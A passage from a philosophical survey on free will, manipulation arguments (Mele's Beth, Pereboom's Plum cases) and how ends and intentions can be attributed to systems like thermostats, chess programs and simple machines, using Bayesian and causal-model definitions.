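Frankfurt thinks the willing addict can be responsible, because he denies that responsibility requires freedom of the will. He thinks it is enough that someone does what he wants because he wants to, and that the will that moves him is his because he wants it to be. The willing addict's craving moves him partly because of his physiology and partly because he wants it to.

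One may doubt that his approval makes any difference when the craving would have been enough by itself. Greenspan describes a cleaner example from one of Frankfurt's later essays. Someone who does not know he is addicted to a drug takes it simply because he likes its effects. His addiction would have made him take it anyway, but like Black in the earlier example, it plays no part in what actually happens.

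Greenspan thinks that people can be responsible for acting on desires they disown. She once resolved to stop smoking, then gave in under the pressure of finishing a paper. Her will was not free by Frankfurt's account, but she thinks she was responsible because she could have exercised self-control. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is different because Frankfurt stipulates that his craving is irresistible. Most smokers are probably more like Greenspan, so disowning the desire to smoke will not usually excuse them.

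A lack of second-order volitions does not always excuse someone either. Greenspan's cat decides whether to come when she calls, but he has no wishes about which of his desires should move him. A person could be just as unreflective about smoking, but Greenspan would still hold that person responsible because people, unlike cats, can generally reflect on their desires and change what they do as a result.

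Frankfurt's account explains why people want freedom of the will, since having it satisfies their desires about which desires move them to act. It is also neutral about determinism, because causes beyond a person's control might give him the will he wants. But it assumes that second-order volitions show what a person really wants. Lecture notes from Pomona College raise the question of whether someone might be freer acting on a first-order desire that she wishes she did not have. Suppose a woman's family taught her to be ashamed of ambition, so that whenever she wants to apply for a better job, she wishes the desire would go away. If she applies anyway, it is not obvious that a force other than her own made her do it.

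### Valuing and desiring

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. Suppose the unwilling addict also has a romantic wish to be a doomed artist, and so half wants the craving to control him. His second-order desires now conflict, as his first-order desires do. If he does not care which second-order desire prevails, he is a wanton about those desires. If a third-order desire settles the conflict, we can ask whether he cares if that desire prevails.

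Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He wrote that when a person identifies himself "decisively" with a desire, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson replied that either this stops the series arbitrarily or the commitment is what matters, not the order of the desire. In that case, it might as well be commitment to a course of action. People deciding what to do usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on.

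The objection seems right. A desire does not gain authority over other desires just by being about them, and it can have less authority than they do, as in the case of the woman who is ashamed of her ambition.

Watson distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he may see nothing good in doing so. Watson says people's values are the principles and ends they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as making for a good and defensible life. These values, together with their factual beliefs, yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. A free agent can turn those judgements into action. An agent acts unfreely when her own motivation prevents her from doing so.

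This allows Watson to keep the traditional definition of freedom as being able to get what one wants, as long as what someone "most wants" is understood as what she most values. When a kleptomaniac who thinks stealing is wrong steals anyway, his own will keeps him from getting what he most wants. We would miss this obstacle if we inferred people's values entirely from their actions, because he would then seem to value what he stole more than his honesty.

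Watson points out that people value eating and sex largely because of the appetites involved, and would be sorry to lose those appetites, so he does not simply side with reason against appetite. Some desires that conflict with a person's values come from upbringing rather than appetite. Someone who was taught as a child that divorce is wicked may be reluctant to leave a marriage that she sees no reason to preserve. On Watson's account, this reluctance does not express her values. The same is true of a woman's shame about her ambition, if she thinks on reflection that there is nothing wrong with being ambitious.

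Watson also argues that people cannot detach themselves from their values as they can from their desires. Someone can reject a particular value, but only by relying on other values. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything, and Watson thinks she would lose her identity as an agent. This is plausible, but it shows only that agents need some values, not that each of a person's values is more her own than any of her desires.

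Watson later thought that his account was too rationalistic. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he noted that people sometimes eagerly do things they do not think best, because those things are fun or thrilling. A surgeon might race motorcycles at weekends even though she thinks it is foolish for someone who depends on her hands. She loves it and has no regrets. Her judgement conflicts with her motivation, as the kleptomaniac's does, yet racing seems as much her own as anything she does.

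Ordinary weakness of will presents another difficulty. A guest who eats dessert against his better judgement differs from an addict, presumably because he could have refused it. Watson's view allows for this difference, since it requires only the capacity to act on one's values. But he admits that he has not shown that compulsive agents are *unable* to get what they most want. That would require an account of ability, which is hard to give, as attempts to analyse "could have done otherwise" have shown.

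### Wholeheartedness, policies and the missing agent

Frankfurt's later essays explain what makes a commitment decisive. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared making such a commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures can check her answer, and then check the check, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would agree. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he added that a wholehearted person is satisfied with her commitment, meaning that she has no inclination to change it. This satisfaction is an absence of resistance rather than another desire she would need to endorse, so the regress does not begin again.

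A wholehearted person can still have unwelcome cravings. On Greenspan's reading of Frankfurt, she would have had free will as a smoker if she had decisively resolved to stop and succeeded, even if she still wanted cigarettes. Greenspan suggests that wholeheartedness is a better requirement for free will than for responsibility, since people can be to blame for what they do half-heartedly.

However, Bratman pointed out that someone might stop resisting a desire, and so be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, only because he is depressed or exhausted. If the unwilling addict becomes too tired to mind his craving, he is less divided than before, but it would be odd to say that the craving has become his own.

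Bratman's alternative relies on policies, which are general intentions such as the intention to exercise every Monday. In essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), he argued that some policies concern what to count as a reason. A recovering addict, for example, might have a policy of giving his craving no weight in his decisions. Roughly, agents govern themselves when such policies guide their decisions and do not conflict with their other policies of this kind.

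This gives Bratman an answer to why some attitudes have more authority than others. Plans and policies coordinate what a person does over months and years. Philosophers who follow Locke on personal identity think psychological connections over time make someone the same person, and Bratman thinks plans and policies help create these connections. Plans and policies also settle questions that a person's values leave open. Someone might think a life in medicine and a life in music would be equally good. If she chooses medicine and then gives her musical ambitions little weight, her policy rather than her values explains why. The racing surgeon might likewise have a policy of giving weight to thrills at weekends.

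But a person can become alienated from a policy too. Someone who resolved in hard times never to borrow money may keep refusing loans long after the resolution has come to seem like somebody else's rule. People who run to help a fallen child are usually not following a policy, although the act is plainly theirs. Bratman seems to have described one strong form of ownership, but there can be others.

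On the standard account of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), J. David Velleman objected that the agent does nothing in this account and is only the place where these events happen. In one of his examples, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but the friend's remarks provoke him and they part in anger. He later realises that old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had shaped what he said. His own attitudes caused his words, but he may feel that he played no part in causing them.

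Adding second-order volitions, values or policies does not solve the problem, because they too might produce an action without the agent's participation. Reid would have answered that the agent himself must cause the action. Velleman wanted to avoid this special kind of cause, so he looked for a motive that performs the agent's role of weighing other motives and supporting one of them. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. People cannot criticise this desire without using it, because criticising a motive means looking for reasons for and against acting on it.

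This is an ingenious way to end the regress, but it portrays agents as too reasonable. When the guest eats dessert against his better judgement, his desire to act in accordance with reasons is weaker than his desire for dessert. Velleman can say that the guest acted in a less than full sense, but he would say the same of the unwilling addict. It seems fair to tell the guest that he has only himself to blame, but much less fair to say this to the addict.

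### Installing the whole structure

On all these accounts, whether an action is a person's own depends on how her attitudes are arranged when she acts. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" for this reason. Such accounts can explain what is wrong with Allison's brainwashed walk if she would disown the desire behind it. But a more thorough brainwasher could also make her want that desire to be her will, value dog-walking above everything else, and adopt a policy of ignoring the weather. She would then meet the conditions set by all these accounts.

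In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson noted that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he admitted that the problem of brainwashing affects his own account as much as Frankfurt's. Kane, in *Free Will: New Directions for an Ancient Problem*, makes a similar point using B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which a community conditions its members from birth to want only what they can have. Like Berlin's contented slave, the members face no frustration, but they are also content with their own desires. The community's founder calls it the freest place on earth. Kane thinks its members lack a deeper freedom because other people have decided what they will want.

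Frankfurt accepted the implication. He imagined that someone had deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, and held that this person and the addict might both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment, each of whom is fully responsible for its going on. The comparison shows that two people can be fully responsible for one outcome. It does not show that the addict remains responsible when someone else has shaped his will, because neither person at the switches made the other want the light on.

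The best-known case against structuralism is Alfred Mele's, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons that she has thought about carefully over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann work so hard, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth does not know that this has happened. She now works as Ann does, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The argument runs:

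1. Ann and Beth now have the same relevant values and would endorse them in the same way.
2. Ann works autonomously, but Beth does not.
3. So whether someone acts autonomously depends partly on how she came to have her values.

Mele concludes that an autonomous agent must not have acquired the relevant values through a process that bypassed her capacities to control her own mental life. Such values undermine Beth's autonomy only while she cannot shed them. This restriction is sensible because if Beth could give up her new values after thinking about them for twenty years, but chose to keep them, it would be strange to insist that her work still belonged to the dean.

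A defender of structuralism has to reject step 2. He can agree that the dean has done Beth a terrible wrong and that she has lost a life she had good reason to prefer, but argue that we are reacting to these facts and not to how her mind works now. This is partly convincing, since a life forced on a person can become hers. But it is hard to believe about the first morning, when the old Beth would have been horrified by what the new one was doing.

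Mele does not think that all manipulation has this effect. In a later example, a man called Carl gets urges to snack, and a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him one more each day. Carl usually resists these urges but occasionally gives in. It would be implausible to excuse him for giving in to the urges the manipulator causes but not for giving in to the others, since he can resist both equally well.

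The damage also doesn't seem to require a manipulator, although a manipulator would give Beth someone to resent. If a lightning strike had changed her values, it would have bypassed her judgement just as thoroughly. De Marco considers cases in which a machine makes the change, and concludes that they give people who think the problem is the bypassing of judgement no reason to focus on manipulators instead.

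### Pereboom's four cases

Mele's case shows at most that certain histories undermine autonomy. Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue for the stronger conclusion that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. By "responsible" he means deserving blame or praise simply for having acted as one did, whether or not the blame or praise does any good.

McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, gives the general form of such arguments:

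1. An agent who is manipulated in a certain way into doing something does not do it freely and is not responsible for it.
2. An agent manipulated in this way does not differ in any relevant respect from a normal agent whose action is determined.
3. So a normal agent whose action is determined does not act freely and is not responsible for it.

Pereboom supports the second premise with a series of four cases, which he developed in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each one, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He also satisfies all the main compatibilist conditions each time. His desire to kill her is not irresistible, he acts in character, he endorses the desire that moves him, he responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and he is generally able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. The cases differ only in what caused him to be like this:

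1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by a technology like radio. They produce each step of the reasoning that leads him to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to be often selfish, but they cannot control him directly. The programme causes him to reason as he does.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being whose family and community trained him to be often selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
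4. Determinism is true, and Plum is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing who is often selfish.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible for the murder in Case 1. Case 2 adds a delay between the scientists' work and the murder, which does not seem to matter, so Plum should not be responsible there either. Case 3 replaces the scientists with strict parents, which only makes the causes less strange, and Case 4 makes them more general. If no step introduces a relevant difference, Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

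The argument is powerful because it does not depend on a flaw in any particular compatibilist account. If a compatibilist proposes another condition on freedom, Pereboom can add it to all four cases. But the first premise relies entirely on our reaction to the manipulated Plum, and the second fails if any two successive cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility.

### Replies

McKenna distinguishes two kinds of reply. "Soft-line" replies accept that the manipulated agent is unfree but deny that ordinary determined agents are like him, while "hard-line" replies resist the claim that he is unfree.

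John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) is the basis for an important soft-line reply. On their account, people are responsible for an action only if it came from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an overwhelming urge. To test whether it is reasons-responsive, we hold the process fixed and vary the reasons. The agent must be able to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and she must be such that she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

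An addict who would take the drug whatever the reasons against it fails this test, but one who would refrain if a police officer were watching may pass it. The standard seems too low, as Mele showed with an agoraphobic who would leave his house if it were on fire but cannot leave it for his daughter's wedding next door. We would not usually blame him for missing the wedding, even though there is one situation in which he would go out.

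According to Fischer and Ravizza, a mechanism becomes the agent's own when she takes responsibility for it. She must see that her choices affect the world and accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the results. She must also base these beliefs on appropriate evidence. Children normally come to think of themselves this way as their parents praise and scold them. On this account, Ann owns the mechanism that leads her to work, but Beth has not taken responsibility for the one the brainwashers gave her.

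A brainwasher could presumably also install the belief that one is responsible. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that an implanted belief would not rest on the right kind of evidence. But if the scientists in Case 2 programmed Plum at birth, he could have years of ordinary experience and form the belief as other people do. It is then unclear what a child trained to be selfish has that Plum lacks. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes Fischer's strategy as soft-line, at least initially, and replies that Plum owns his mechanism about as much in Case 1 as in Case 2, which should push Fischer towards a hard-line reply.

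Other soft-line replies focus on Case 1. If scientists produce each of Plum's thoughts, Plum may not be reasoning at all. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, argues that Pereboom's argument is untenable and that compatibilism survives it. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) contends that direct manipulation removes intentional agency as well as freedom. If so, we can't infer anything from our reaction to Case 1 about ordinary agents, who do act intentionally.

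This is a good objection to Case 1 as Pereboom first described it. In 2014 he revised the case so that the scientists press a button just before Plum begins to reason, which makes his reasoning more selfish. Hunger can also make people more selfish for a while, and they remain agents. But the revised case is less disturbing, so more readers may be willing to hold Plum responsible.

McKenna expects that each time a compatibilist finds a condition that the manipulated agent fails to meet, the incompatibilist will be able to change the case so that the agent meets it. Compatibilists could avoid this only by showing that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to show it. So he recommends a hard-line reply. He claims only that it is not clear that Plum lacks freedom and responsibility in Case 1, not that Plum has them.

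To defend this, he takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum is like anyone we might meet. He can feel remorse or pride, resents injuries, is grateful for kindness, and grew up in the normal way. Someone with no settled view about determinism should not assume either that Plum is responsible or that he is not. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, she should have the same attitude to Plum in Cases 3, 2 and 1.

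To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose she initially thinks the probability that Plum is responsible is 0.5 in Case 4 and 0.1 in Case 1. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, she should give them the same probability, but their similarity doesn't determine which figure she should change. Pereboom expects her to reduce the 0.5, because her reaction to Case 1 is clearer. McKenna can admit that she should reduce it somewhat, perhaps to 0.4, as long as she also raises the 0.1.

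McKenna gives two reasons for not letting Case 1 decide the matter. First, some real cases support the opposite verdict. Nomy Arpaly has pointed out that a religious conversion or the birth of a child can transform someone's values without her choosing this, and we still hold her responsible for what she does afterwards. McKenna adds the example of a woman who watched a parent die slowly when chemotherapy was new and brutal. The experience taught her not to waste her life, and she regards it as a source of her freedom. Second, people learned to apply the concept of responsibility in ordinary situations, so their judgements about ordinary lives should be more reliable than their judgements about a professor controlled by radio.

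The second reason is fair, but it does not help only compatibilists. Some ordinary lives also make us hesitate. Kane describes the trial of a young man who has beaten someone to death. As observers hear about the neglect and abuse he suffered as a child, they shift some, but not all, of their anger to his parents. Their reaction fits both the incompatibilist explanation that his childhood determined his character and the explanation that it damaged his ability to respond to other people.

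### Where the accounts disagree

The table compares the accounts on three cases. The third is McKenna's case of a woman who learned from her parent's death to value life. Some entries apply an account to a case that the account's author did not discuss.

| | An unwilling addict takes the drug | Brainwashed Beth works all weekend | A woman acts on values from her upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frankfurt** | Not his own | Her own, if she is wholehearted | Her own, if she is wholehearted |
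| **Watson** | Not his own, if he values abstaining | Her own by his 1975 test, which he later doubted could handle brainwashing | Her own, if she would defend those values on reflection |
| **Bratman** | Not his own, if he has a policy against giving the craving weight | Her own, if her new policies guide her without conflict | Her own, if her policies support it |
| **Velleman** | Not fully his own | Her own, if she works because she sees reason to | Her own, if she sees reason to |
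| **Mele** | Not autonomous, if he cannot resist | Not autonomous | Autonomous, unless the process bypassed her capacities |
| **Fischer and Ravizza** | Not responsible, if the craving does not respond to reasons | Not responsible | Responsible |
| **Kane** | Not responsible, unless he became an addict through his own undetermined choices | Not responsible | Responsible only if earlier undetermined choices helped form her character |
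| **Pereboom** | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible, if determinism is true |
| **McKenna** | Not free, if he cannot resist | Not clearly unfree | Free and responsible |

Some of these verdicts are compatible. Frankfurt, Watson, Bratman and Velleman mainly ask whether an action expresses the agent, while Kane and Pereboom ask whether she deserves praise or blame for it. Someone could hold that Beth's work expresses who she now is, but that she deserves no credit for being industrious because the dean made her so.

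Argument can settle other disagreements. Watson's objection does not depend on how anyone feels about addicts. If being second-order does not give a desire authority, Frankfurt needs another source of authority, which his later essays try to supply. If Ann and Beth have the same structure, a purely structural account must imply the same verdict on both, even if that verdict is unattractive.

Our judgment about whether Beth acts autonomously rests mostly on intuition, as does the first premise of Pereboom's argument. The woman in the third column presents the opposite problem for Pereboom, because he denies that she is responsible and accepts that most people would disagree. He counts this against his view, though he thinks we can still celebrate what she has made of her life. McKenna accepts that it is uncomfortable to say that Plum might be free in Case 1. Each view is consistent but has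 an implausible consequence, and Pereboom and McKenna disagree about which consequence is worse.

Compatibilists and incompatibilists mostly share the intuition that manipulated agents are unfree, but Sripada notes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that they explain it differently. Incompatibilists attribute it to the agent's lack of ultimate control, and many compatibilists attribute it to damage that the manipulation did to his mind. When Sripada asked people about a manipulated agent, their tendency to call him unfree depended on whether they thought his capacities were impaired. This complicates Pereboom's argument, because his manipulated agent, Plum, has no such impairment. If readers tacitly imagine one anyway, their reaction to Case 1 is not evidence about determinism. Pereboom could reply that careful readers still find Plum unfree when they keep his intact capacities in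 mind, but that would need a separate test.

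## What it takes to attribute an end or an intention to a system

The accounts of ownership all start with someone who already wants things, and they disagree about which wants are the person's own. Ann loves her work, and the unwilling addict wants to stop. But we cannot assume that a machine or a simple animal wants anything. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a locked gate. If it was trying to get through, the gate has frustrated it. If it just rolls forward until something stops it, it had no aim for the gate to frustrate.

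We need to know whether a system has ends before we can ask whether it is free. Nonfrustration requires an end, and so does noninterference, though less obviously. Options are open only to something that could try to take them, and a thing without ends cannot try. Freedom of choice requires a will, which a system without ends also lacks.

It takes less to have an end than to have an intention, since a system could pursue something without ever committing itself to it.

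### Reasons, causes and commitments

Much of the modern work on intention goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). Linne's *Intention and Reasons for Action* sets out the three uses of the word that Anscombe distinguished. "I am going to move the table" expresses an intention for the future. "I am moving the table" describes an intentional action. "I am moving the table with the intention of serving dinner on it" gives the intention with which the speaker acts.

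Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in roughly the sense that asks for the agent's reason. If we ask Allison why she is reaching for the leash, she can answer that she is going to walk the dog. If we ask why she is waking the neighbour's baby, she may answer that she had no idea she was, in which case she is not waking the baby intentionally. A blog post, *setiya on intentional action* (2009), quotes Anscombe's remark that the question does not apply when the agent answers this way.

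Asking "Why?" repeatedly also shows how an agent's means and ends fit together. Allison is reaching for the leash to walk the dog, and walking the dog to give him exercise. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that for Anscombe these answers reverse the order of the agent's reasoning, which runs from end to means. Allison reasoned from the dog's need for exercise to reaching for the leash.

Requiring agents to know what they are doing seems too strict. The blog post discusses Donald Davidson's example of a teacher who is trying to make ten carbon copies and doubts that he is pressing hard enough. If all ten come out, it is natural to say that he made ten copies intentionally, though he did not know at the time that he was making ten.

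Davidson's own account, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), was that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief cause what they do. Allison wants the dog to have exercise and believes that a walk will provide it, and together these cause her to set off. The causal claim distinguishes the reasons people act on from reasons they merely have. Larry may have had a reason to go to Gus the Barber for cream soda, but his desire for a haircut made him go.

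The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) recounts Davidson's case of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His desire to live and his belief about the rope caused his hand to open, but he did not drop his companion intentionally. The right way has proved very difficult to specify.

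Davidson's early account also has trouble with intentions for the future. A woman who intends to see a dentist next month may not have done anything about it yet, in which case her desire and belief haven't caused any action. Davidson later accepted that intending is a state of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most work since then has followed him, though some philosophers inspired by Anscombe resist the idea. Bratman's view that intentions are commitments explains what this state does. Once the woman intends to go, she stops debating whether to, finds out how to get there, and turns down other engagements for that hour.

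The three accounts differ in what they require of a non-human system. Anscombe's question is hard to apply to anything that cannot be aware of what it is doing. Davidson's account requires only that something plays the role of a desire and a belief and causes the behaviour, although Davidson himself doubted that creatures without language have beliefs. Bratman's account requires that the system makes plans and keeps to them.

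### A thermostat and a chess program

Dennett proposed a more relaxed approach, the intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting on them. In the physical stance, we predict what it will do from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts the two using a falling stone. Newtonian physics predicts the stone's parabolic path directly. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path.

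As List quotes him, Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. A good chess program easily qualifies. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, anyone who knows the game can predict, without seeing the program's code, that the program will probably take the queen because it is trying to win. Predicting the same move from the code would take an enormous amount of calculation, and from the currents in the computer's circuits it would be hopeless.

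The thermostat is a borderline case. If we say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 17, we can correctly predict that it will turn on the heating. But the rule that the heating comes on whenever the reading falls below the setting predicts this just as well and just as simply. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

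Many people object that Dennett's criterion makes agency depend on who is looking. List also judges whether a system is an agent by whether intentional explanations of it succeed, but on his realist reading, their success is evidence that the system is an agent and does not make it one. He compares this to gravity. Physicists explain the motions of bodies well by assuming that there is gravity, which is good evidence that gravity exists, but their explanations do not bring it into existence.

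Dennett and List would presumably agree about the chess program. They could disagree about an endgame table, which stores the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Someone who plays against the table can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win, which seems to make it an intentional system by Dennett's criterion. List could say that its play was evidence of agency, but that we learned more when we looked inside and found only stored moves. List's view seems better here because it explains why looking inside is worthwhile.

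List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved. Anscombe illustrated a similar contrast with a shopper and a detective who follows him, noting down what he buys. If the shopper's basket does not match his list, he changes what is in the basket, but the detective corrects his list. The thermostat's reading resembles a belief because it changes to match the room, like the detective's list. Its setting resembles a desire because the heating changes the room to match it, as the shopper changes his basket to match his list. But we can explain everything the thermostat does without mentioning beliefs or desires, so on the realist reading we have little evidence that it is an agent, and if it has an end at all, it has one only in a very thin sense.

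Even the chess program may have an end without having intentions as Bratman understands them. Suppose it calculates each move from scratch. It may move a knight towards the enemy king three times in a row, but it was not committed to the third move when it made the first. A program that stored a plan and reconsidered it only when its opponent did something unexpected would be much closer to having an intention.

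### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does, and compares two hypotheses about it. On the device hypothesis, the system follows a rule that connects inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". On the agent hypothesis, it has a goal and usually takes whichever action serves the goal best. If the observer initially thinks the hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

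P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

P(behaviour | agent) is the probability that the system would have behaved as it did if it were an agent. An agent could have many possible goals, so this is an average over them, weighted by how plausible the observer finds each one beforehand. P(behaviour | device) is a similar average over the rules a device could follow.

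One way to set the weights is to favour short descriptions, halving the weight for each extra bit that a description needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simplest rule for a thermostat takes 20 bits and the simplest goal takes 21, and that both predict its behaviour perfectly. If we ignore all other descriptions, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is:

2⁻²¹ / (2⁻²¹ + 2⁻²⁰) = 1/3

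If the description in terms of a goal were one bit shorter, the probability would be 2/3. A small change in how we describe a thermostat therefore changes the conclusion. Conclusions about game-playing programs are usually less sensitive to such changes. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo, a go-playing program, that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

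One test of the method used a triangle that the experimenter steered around a simulated grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis was that the triangle had one of the balloons as its goal. The device hypothesis was that it followed a rule that chose each step from the previous step and whatever was directly in front. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, its path was over 200 million times more probable on the device hypothesis. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable on the agent hypothesis, so the probability that it was an agent was about 0.999. The evidence also strongly favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was so hard to get to that arriving at all was strong evidence of a goal.

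In another case, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device hypothesis fitted this path better than the hypothesis of an agent with a single fixed goal, but the agent hypothesis was strongly favoured once it allowed for changes of goal. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. The method also has to choose between agent and device, even when neither describes the system well. When the triangle moved at random, the probability that it was a device was 0.92, although no simple rule explained its path.

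A deeper problem with the contrast between devices and agents is that a rule connecting inputs to outputs can itself describe the pursuit of a goal. A chess program, for example, follows something like "Work out which move is most likely to win, and play it." If the device hypothesis covers every rule a computer could follow, it includes rules that imitate agents. Orseau and colleagues recognise that a device description is then longer than an agent description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that turns goals into behaviour.

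One remedy is to give less weight to rules that take a long time to compute. But the time spent planning is not counted against the agent hypothesis, so everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This is reasonable, but we can't determine from the system itself whether the penalty should be doubled or tripled. They accept this dependence on the observer and call the result "a relative definition of agency" in their subtitle.

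### Which outcomes an agent intends

Even if we are sure that a system is an agent, we may not know what its ends are. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring ends, because an action's intended effects occur together with many others. Someone who puts a coin in a coffee machine gets a coffee, becomes poorer and uses up some water and electricity. Watching her is not enough to show that she wanted the coffee, though we assume she did.

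*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention *with which* an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to prefer the action it took. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were going to grow anyway.

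To illustrate the definition, suppose a machine can press a button or stay idle. Pressing the button makes a noise and opens a gate, which lets a parcel slide through to its recipient. The machine assigns a value of −1 to pressing the button, 10 to the delivery and 0 to the noise. Pressing is therefore worth 10 − 1 = 9 and idling is worth 0, so the machine presses. To find out what it intends, we suppose each outcome in turn is guaranteed whatever the machine does, and check whether idling would then be at least as good as pressing.

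| What we guarantee | Value of idling | Value of pressing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 | The machine presses the button |
| The delivery | 10 | 9 | It intends the delivery |
| The open gate, with delivery following | 10 | 9 | It intends to open the gate, as a means |
| The noise | 0 | 9 | The noise is a side effect |

An agent may also have several reasons for an action, none of which would be enough to make the alternative as good. Suppose that two parcels slide through the gate, each worth 10, so that pressing the button is worth 19. If we guarantee only one delivery, idling is worth 10, which is less than 19. If we guarantee both, idling is worth 20. The definition therefore allows for sets of outcomes. An agent that does *a* intends an outcome *o* if there is a set of outcomes Y, which includes *o*, and an alternative action *b*, such that:

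1. Expected value of *a* ≤ expected value of *b* when Y is fixed as *a* would have made it.
2. No smaller set than Y meets condition 1.

The machine with two parcels intends both deliveries, because they meet condition 1 together but not separately. Condition 2 excludes side effects. Guaranteeing the noise along with both deliveries would also make idling better, but the noise contributes nothing to that result, so the machine does not intend it.

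This conclusion about the gate assumes that the parcel slides through by itself. If the machine also had to push the parcel, idling would not be worthwhile even if the gate were guaranteed to be open. But with that guarantee, pushing the parcel without opening the gate would be better than doing both, so the machine would still intend to open the gate, provided that we count pushing alone as one of its alternatives. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something it values. The opening of the gate lies on such a path, unlike the noise.

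This distinction matters for freedom of action. Muffling the machine's noise interferes with neither its means nor its end. Jamming the gate blocks its means, and also frustrates its end unless the machine can deliver the parcel another way.

### The best outcome and the likely side effect

Ward and colleagues based their definition on an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who ask separately whether an agent intended an action and whether it intended an outcome. On their view, an agent intended an action only if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected value. They apply this to the climber by saying that he had no other choice when he let go. They also note that someone who acts with a gun to his head acts intentionally only if we count refusing as something he could have done. The same question arises about threats and freedom of action.

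For outcomes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use nearly the same test, in which we guarantee something and look at the alternatives, but they use it only to find which *variables* the agent intends to affect. The agent then intends the value it would like best among those it thinks possible. This works well for their example, in which a doctor performs a dangerous operation and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, and survival was the better outcome, so she did not intend the death.

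Ward and colleagues object that the best possible outcome may be one that the agent cannot influence. Suppose that on one day in ten a courier collects the parcel and delivers it early, whatever the machine does, and that early delivery is worth 12. The machine cannot tell in advance which days these are. Pressing the button is worth:

(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 12) − 1 = 9.2

Idling is worth 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the machine always presses the button. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends early delivery, because that is the best outcome it thinks possible. But early delivery is the only kind the machine cannot affect. Ward and colleagues reach a clearly better answer by applying their test to particular circumstances as well as to outcomes. If delivery on ordinary days were guaranteed, that alone would make idling better, so the machine intends delivery on those days and does not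 intend what the courier does.

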